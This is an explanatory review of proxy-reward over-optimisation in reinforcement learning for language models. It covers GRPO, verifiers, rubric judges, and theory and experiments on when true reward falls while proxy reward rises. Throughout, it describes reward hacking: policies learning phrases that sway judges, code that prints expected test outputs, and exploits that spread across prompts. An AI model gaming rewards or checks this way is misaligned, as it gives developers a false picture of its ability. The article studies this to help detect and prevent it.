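# Does rising reward mean better reasoning? Over-optimisation of proxy rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

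## What is rewarded when a language model is trained to reason

A large language model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, an automatic procedure scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use this method mainly to improve performance in mathematics, programming and other multi-step work. They track the average score during training, and it usually rises. A higher score does not necessarily mean better reasoning, because the score is only a proxy for what the developers want.

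Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The base model is the same model before reinforcement learning.

### From a batch of attempts to an update

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The policy writes several responses, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The scoring procedure gives each response a number. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely, and training moves on to new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model in this way. The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses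 per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses, too many for people to mark by hand.

The usual rule for turning scores into parameter changes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek still used it for the specialist models behind its V4 series in 2026. Older algorithms train a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. The result is a number called the advantage:

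A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the reward of the response. Training makes the response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the magnitude of the advantage determines how strongly training shifts the probability.

If a checker accepts two of eight responses to one problem, and the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the group mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected response gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation matters a little. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

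The formula does not take into account whether an answer is right. Suppose one of the two accepted responses is wrong and was accepted because of a flaw in the checker, while one of the six rejected responses is right but gives 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. The wrong response gets +1.73, the same as the right one, and the correct 0.5 gets −0.58. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. In the standard version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response also gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces a mistake halfway through a response along with the correct ending.

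If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how often this happens on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. With eight responses per problem, 44 per cent of groups have identical rewards. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, the figure is about two in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). With GRPO, the policy therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves some of the time. The same arithmetic gives a rare false acceptance a large effect. If seven responses fail and the checker accepts the eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it solved the problem.

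Variants of the algorithm change these weights without adding information about correctness. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this has the drawback of giving less weight to questions where only a few responses succeeded. DAPO discards groups in which the responses are all correct or all incorrect.

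Most recipes discourage the trained policy from drifting by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far it has moved from the base model or another reference model. *DeepSeekMath* set the strength of this penalty at 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow the drift but put no fixed limit on it.

### Where the score comes from

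The older source of reward is a reward model, a neural network trained to score responses, often from human preferences. People, or another language model, compare pairs of responses, and the network learns to score the preferred one higher. This lets developers train for qualities that no one can write a test for, such as helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawback as compression. The reward model reduces many people's judgements, each made in its own context, to one number, and features that merely accompanied approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, end up raising the score.

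Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open family of language models. In that work, a program checked answers to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a key. For instructions with checkable constraints, small functions tested whether the text obeyed them. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned 0. For code, the check is normally a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. The program or model that decides whether to accept a response is called a verifier. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects.

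DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of reward popular. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, received an accuracy reward based on answer keys and test cases, and an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning inside prescribed tags. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large-scale runs, such models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, where the policy earns reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the training procedure. DeepSeek did use reward models in training R1 for general requests, where no rule exists, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training on that signal risked reward hacking.

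Rules are not exact either, and their error rates vary widely between checkers. Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers have often treated rules as exact, and that one earlier paper called answer matching unhackable.

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use a judge, a language model that grades responses, sometimes against a rubric (a list of criteria). In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which covers training agents to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, a program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the rubric reward is their weighted mean. A report that scored 4, 2 and 0 on criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1 would earn (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6, or about 0.67. The agent also receives rewards for format, citations and tool use, which have less weight. A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the criteria omit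 something important, and a more accurate judge would not correct the omission. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all mention rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the companies document the practice only in part.

The easiest rewards to obtain come from the policy itself. One method treats the most common answer in a group of responses as correct and rewards every response that agrees with it. Others use some measure of the model's own confidence as the reward. None of these methods checks answers against an outside source, so if most of the group makes the same error, training reinforces that error.

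### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whatever its source. The true reward, also called the gold or oracle reward, is the score the designer wants to raise, usually real correctness. Developers seldom have the true reward during a run, since they would train on it if they did. Experimenters therefore build settings in which they can measure both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

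They started from Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", and used the word over-optimisation for pushing a proxy so far that the true objective suffers. Definitions differ in strictness. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) counts only the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. A wider definition is training past the point where the true reward stalls or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is more useful for judging a training run, because further training brings no real improvement once the true reward stalls.

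Over-optimisation is a relation between two curves, whereas reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, and neither implies the other. A policy might cheat on one problem in twenty and improve honestly on the rest, in which case the true reward still climbs. The true reward can also sink without any trick that an observer could name. (Usage is not settled here. Wang and colleagues reserve "reward hacking" for cases where the true reward goes down.)

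Whether a policy counts as over-optimised depends largely on which true reward is used to judge it. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, reward rose on all three kinds of training task, and so did scores on the matching tests. But policies that had moved further from their starting point usually had lower averages over the full set of evaluations, which *Tulu 3* calls over-optimisation. Some of these policies still had the best arithmetic scores.

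### What a rising curve can mean

Rising reward may mean, as developers hope, that the policy now solves problems the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. It may also mean only that the policy is more reliable on problems the base model could already solve some of the time. If the base model gets a problem right in two samples out of eight and the trained policy in all eight, the average reward on that problem has quadrupled, but no new problem has become solvable. *DeepSeekMath* reported a pattern of this sort, in which reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one of the samples was right. Greater reliability is useful even though it is not a new ability, since most users ask a question only once.

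Learning the required format can also raise reward. A checker that looks for the final answer in a box will reject a correct answer written outside it, so a policy that learns to use the box gains reward without getting better at mathematics. R1-Zero could raise its total reward by learning only where the tags go. In the Tülu 3 runs, a response that did not end properly within the length limit scored −10, so learning to finish was worth as much reward as learning to answer correctly.

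Reward can also rise because the policy has memorised the answers to its training problems. Training runs go over the same problems repeatedly, and some of the Tülu 3 experiments went through the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K about 13 times. Benchmark scores can rise for a similar reason if the model's earlier training data contained the test problems or their answers, which is called contamination. Reinforcement learning may then only make the model recall a stored answer more often.

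The reward curve can also rise because the verifier accepts wrong answers. A checker that accepts them at random reinforces no particular behaviour. A false positive is exploitable when the policy can learn to produce its trigger, such as an opening phrase that sways a judge, or a program that prints the outputs the unit tests expect without computing them. Once a few sampled responses contain the trigger, GRPO makes it more frequent. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether an error is exploitable affects the outcome of training more than how common it was at the start.

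These causes mix freely within one run, and the average reward is the same number whichever of them produced it.

### Tests of genuine improvement

Evidence of genuine improvement has to come from outside the training score. The most basic test is whether the model answers unseen problems correctly, as checked by something other than the verifier used in training. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Tidier formatting is unlikely to explain a gain of that size, and there was no judge whose preferences the model could exploit. The result does not show how many of those problems the base model would have solved in repeated attempts. The problems had also been public for months before the model's release, which is why Gupta and Joshi ask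 for benchmarks newer than the model and a direct test for contamination.

Transfer to other tasks is a harder standard. *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning only to English questions related to GSM8K and MATH, yet scores also rose on two Chinese-language benchmarks, from 73.2 to 79.6 per cent and from 84.6 to 88.8, though these are closely related tasks. In the smallest of the final Tülu 3 models, GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent and the overall average rose by 0.4 points. However, the score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.7 to 68.2, and the safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These changes are small and could be partly noise, but they look more like a narrow gain than a general one.

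Coverage is the range of problems that the policy can solve given repeated attempts. Researchers compare pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If pass@1 rises and pass@k does not, the policy has probably become more reliable on problems it could already solve, though researchers dispute how much such comparisons prove.

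The remaining test is whether the steps are sound. A reward for final answers gives the same score to a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working. If the designer also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. *DeepSeekMath* reports better results on two benchmarks when every step of a solution was scored than when the solution received a single score at the end. However, the scorer was a learned reward model, a kind of component that DeepSeek later kept out of R1's reasoning training because policies learned to exploit it. Formal proof comes closest to solving this problem, since a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

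## Theory: when a rising proxy raises the true reward and when it cannot

Under simplifying assumptions, theory can answer part of the question before any training run. The most general result concerns whether any imperfect proxy is safe to maximise without limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, the two rewards are unhackable.

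### Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

A proxy is unhackable if it is equivalent to the true reward, meaning that it ranks all policies the same way, or if it is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score and so cannot guide learning. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable proxies over the set of all stochastic policies.

For a language model answering one prompt, expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, because it is the sum, over all responses, of each response's probability times its reward. If we treat these probabilities as the policy's coordinates, each reward function has one direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Unless this direction is the same for the proxy and the true reward, some small shift of probability raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In tasks with many steps, the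 same argument applies to how often the policy takes each action in each state. It also holds among nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets still leave room to move in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. If the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy becomes hackable. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching to always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

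Skalse and colleagues claimed that any finite set of policies has a non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Two policies, for example, can never meet this condition, and if the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with that ranking or reverses it. The result for finite sets is little help with a language model, because training adjusts the model's probabilities continuously.

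By this standard, a verifier that accepts one wrong answer to one solvable problem is hackable. That covers practically every verifier in use, so the theorem does not distinguish good verifiers from bad ones. It proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training would ever make that change or how much it would lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle get a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead.

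### The covariance condition

Predicting what training will do requires an assumption about the path it takes. A common one is that training maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/b. The best policy is then the base model reweighted by the exponential of the proxy, a standard result that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*:

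π_b(y) = π₀(y) · exp(b · proxy(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At b = 0 the policy is the base model, and a larger b means stronger optimisation.

When b increases slightly, the probability of a response changes at the rate π_b(y) · (proxy(y) − average proxy), so responses with above-average scores gain. Multiplying by the true reward and summing over responses gives the rate at which the expected true reward changes:

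d E[true] / db = E[true · (proxy − E[proxy])] = Cov(true, proxy)

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the same identity for a reweighted distribution of prompts. Replacing the true reward with the proxy in the identity gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls as b increases. The true reward rises only while its covariance with the proxy under the current policy is positive. A good correlation among the base model's responses therefore guarantees only that the true reward rises at the start of training.

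Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They conclude that the true reward never changes direction more than once, but this requires a further assumption about how it varies with the proxy score. If the true reward repeatedly rises and falls as the proxy score increases, it can also change direction more than once as optimisation gets stronger.

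A verifier that only accepts or rejects is easier to analyse. Suppose that on one prompt 20 per cent of the base model's responses are right and accepted, 2 per cent are wrong but accepted, and the other 78 per cent are wrong and rejected. Reweighting multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong among them stays at ten to one. On a second, harder prompt, 0.1 per cent of responses are right and 2 per cent are wrongly accepted.

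| Odds factor for accepted responses | Easier prompt: proxy reward | Easier prompt: true accuracy | Harder prompt: proxy reward | Harder prompt: true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 22% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 74% | 67% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 97% | 88% | 68% | 3.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 91% | 100% | 4.8% |

On the easier prompt, the policy exploits the verifier more often, with wrongly accepted answers growing from 2 to 9 per cent of the output, but true accuracy also more than quadruples. The harder prompt also ends with a perfect proxy reward, but about 95 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong. True accuracy still never falls. In this model, accuracy can fall only if rejected responses are right more often than accepted ones. For example, if 30 per cent of responses are right but in a format that the verifier rejects, and the only responses it accepts are another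 2 per cent that are all wrong, accuracy goes from 30 per cent to zero.

### What real training adds

The calculation treats each prompt as if it had its own policy. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a trick that earns reward on one prompt can become more likely on all of them. Suppose the wrongly accepted answers on both prompts start with the same phrase, and training on hard problems makes this phrase a hundred times more likely, relative to right answers, on the easier prompt. The ratio of right to wrong among that prompt's accepted answers then changes from 20:2 to 20:200, and it ends at 9 per cent correct instead of 91. The factor of a hundred is an illustration, but Wang and colleagues discuss evidence that models carry learned shortcuts over to other tasks. Sound methods can spread in the same way, so a method learned on easier problems might raise the 0.1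 per cent on the harder prompt before the exploit dominates.

On hard problems, the model samples the exploit more often than a correct answer. With eight samples per group, about 15 per cent of groups for the harder prompt contain a wrongly accepted answer and about 0.8 per cent contain a correct one, so early updates mostly reinforce the exploit.

Unlike simple reweighting, GRPO also changes the relative probabilities of accepted responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, group the responses to a prompt into distinct approaches and derive how GRPO moves probability between them. Among correct approaches, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. The equations depend only on the rewards, so the same should hold for a wrong approach that the verifier always accepts. If the right answers on the easier prompt were spread over twenty approaches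 at 1 per cent each, and the exploit were a single approach at 2 per cent, true accuracy would first rise and then fall towards zero. In these equations, a solution or exploit that starts at zero probability stays there, though in a real model training on other prompts could still produce it.

### Random verifier errors

The errors so far were systematic, since the verifier always accepted the same wrong answers. Suppose instead that its errors are random, with one fixed false positive rate for all wrong responses and one fixed false negative rate for all right ones. The quantity that matters is then

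J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals the difference between the average reward of a right response and that of a wrong one. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier with negative J rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. For an accept-or-reject verifier, the covariance from the previous argument is a(1 − a)J, where a is the current accuracy, so it has the same sign as J.

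Rad and colleagues work out what this means for GRPO. On average, the advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong approach, the share w of wrong responses changes over time as

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero and accuracy rises towards 100 per cent. If J is zero, there is no systematic movement, and if J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Random noise with positive J therefore changes the speed of learning but not where it ends. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, J = 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps.

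This conclusion holds only while J stays positive, which is guaranteed if the verifier's errors are random but not if they are systematic. On the easier prompt above, 80 per cent of responses are initially wrong and the verifier accepts one in 40 of these (2 per cent of all responses), so J = 0.975. As training removes the wrong answers that the verifier rejects, those it accepts make up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, until J falls to zero and accuracy stalls at 91 per cent. A high J measured on the base model's responses therefore does not rule out a low ceiling on accuracy later in training.

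The conclusion also holds only for training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty, so a weaker signal leads to lower accuracy however long training lasts. When J is negative, the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit-test results as ground truth and randomly flipped them at chosen rates. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 1,410 steps, repeating each setting five times. The base model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

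| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed has weaker support, because the runs stopped while the noisy ones were still well behind. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer responses, which exceed the length limit and get zero reward even when they might have been right. This would lower the effective J further.

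In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, so J alone does not determine the outcome. σ offers a partial explanation. At an accuracy of 12.8 per cent, the signal strength J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. But it is also about 1.5 for the run at J = 0.7, which improved much more than either. This may be partly because the 70 per cent false negative rate in one of the J = 0.3 runs leaves most groups of eight with no accepted response, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Results also differ between models. Gupta and Joshi point to an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

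### Guarantees for imperfect proxies

If the true reward may eventually fall, the obvious remedy is to stop training before it does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when this is provably possible, again treating policies as points and rewards as directions. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90 degrees, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, for example because the probability of some action has reached zero, it can only continue along that face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

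Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They paired randomly drawn true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and found a drop in true reward in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The unhackability theorem cannot provide such a frequency, but there is no reason to expect the same figure for language models and unit tests.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training continues as long as the proxy gained per unit of movement stays above sin θ times its steepest possible value. With a limit of 30 degrees, training stops when the rate of gain has fallen to half the maximum. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as some true reward within the angle could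 start to fall. A more basic problem for language models is that developers rarely have a trustworthy value for θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if their value is too small.

A KL penalty is the more common safeguard, but whether it works depends partly on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as true utility plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true utility.

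When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the base model by producing an enormous error very rarely. A score of one million on one response in 100,000 raises the average by 10. If the base model produces such a score with probability 10⁻¹⁸, which is possible with a heavy tail, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the probability falls off exponentially, to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, the divergence is about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit when the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit.

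They sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. A verifier that gives 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy tail, which rules out this failure. That doesn't mean the reassuring theorem applies, because such a verifier can only overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones, so its errors are never independent of the truth. On the harder prompt above, 95 per cent of the answers still end up wrong. For learned reward models, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds an upper bound on the true gain, which grows with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

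In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. They define it as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In one of their simulations, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal driving. A policy trained to maximise average speed made the automated cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the automated ones waited indefinitely.

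Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which, like KL, measures how far the policy has moved, but it penalises responses that the base policy almost never gives much more heavily. On the easier prompt above, r is 0.94, and the guaranteed accuracy after full optimisation is at least 73 per cent, while the actual accuracy is 91 per cent. On the harder prompt, r is only 0.22, and the guarantee is about 2.5 per cent, while the actual accuracy is 4.8 per cent. Neither case would count as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because accuracy ends above the base model's in both. The definition therefore misses cases where nearly all the reward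 is undeserved.

Policies trained without a penalty scored far below the base policy in all five environments. In one environment, a language model was trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model and the unpenalised policy scored 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The larger model was also a proxy for the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

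### Exploitable errors under GRPO

None of these results covers false positives that the policy can learn to trigger, the case that matters most for training on verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change over time, but do not model how the policy's learning changes them. A theory of exploitable errors would have to predict how soon the policy samples the trigger, how fast GRPO amplifies it relative to correct solutions, and how far it spreads to prompts that the policy already often solved without it. The trigger's starting frequency and the extra reward it brings should both matter, but without such a theory only experiments can show how much.

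## Experiments with learned reward models: the rise and fall of the true reward

Tracking the true reward throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, because the differences are small. Gao and colleagues therefore use a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. They use it to label the better response in each pair, train smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimise a policy against one of the smaller models. Because the gold model can score any response without more human judgements, they can plot the true and proxy rewards side by side.

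### The founding experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policies were GPT-3 models already fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs to test the proxies. They rescaled the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero and the gold scores had a variance of one.

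They optimised against the proxies in two ways. The simpler one, best-of-n selection, samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selection amounts to a new policy whose KL divergence from the old one is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO.

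In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

The constant a governs the early gain and b governs how quickly the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the first using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

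If, for illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where log d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, which gives d ≈ 4.5 and a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls back to zero where log d = a/b = 2.5, at a KL divergence of about 148. The last column of the table uses the same example with a smaller b.

| KL divergence | True reward, b = 0.4 | True reward, b = 0.3 |
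|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.46 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 3.05 |
| 200 | −0.84 | 2.90 |

The peak is quite flat. When b = 0.4, stopping at a KL divergence of 5 or 50 instead of 20 reduces the gain by only about 15 per cent. But a developer who could see only the proxy reward could not detect the peak, and at a KL divergence of 200 the policy is worse than it was before training.

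### Why the true reward falls, and what delays it

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each additional unit of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) units of true reward, or half a unit if the variances are equal. The true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

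Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy's responses becoming less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the training pairs, so the proxy learns to give longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment did not separate it from other possible causes.

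Larger proxies delayed the fall in the gold reward. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while *b* shrank steadily as they grew, much like the change from 0.4 to 0.3 in the table. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but showing it the same comparisons four times made no difference.

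Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger policy exploits a given proxy faster, but it comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their laws may fail for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

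The KL penalty, though widely used, did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. This is compatible with the large benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues found, because their unpenalised policies had gone far past the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that their own result may depend on the training settings.

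Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training and fit a new proxy to them. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up to d, splitting a run into k equal stages adds b · d · log k to the final true reward. In the invented case, four stages would raise the true reward at d = 4.5 from about 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues calculated this benefit from their formula but did not test it, and they expect the formula to be inaccurate when the stages are very short.

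### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, provides one, the square-root law mentioned earlier, √(min{log M, K}), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

The argument treats training as a search for the best response in a pool. Suppose the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and perhaps only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data can therefore help to choose among about 2pM candidates, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log m). The KL budget imposes a limit of its own, σ√(2K), because it restricts how selective the policy can be. Together these give

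gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, while a larger one lets the policy keep optimising after the data can no longer show which responses are better. If p is 1 per cent and M is 100,000, log(pM) is about 6.9. Ten times as many comparisons would justify a budget of 9.2 but raise the ceiling on the gain by only 14 per cent. Because nobody has measured p, developers can use this rule to decide how fast the budget should grow, but not how large it should be.

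The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 responses, and each proxy then selected the best of N, for many values of N. The outcome was the highest average gold reward at any N.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in √M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0 per cent, which is not significantly different, although √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies better when the labels were free of noise. The data clearly show that returns diminish very fast, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

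The main fits test only how the peak depends on M. The researchers needed the gold reward to find each peak, and a developer cannot see that reward. They also did not train a policy. They used best-of-N selection and, as a check, reweighted the same 8,192 responses by their proxy scores. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

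### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of responses. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and compares both probabilities with those under a reference model. The policy thereby acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of

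β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and a smaller β lets the policy move further away.

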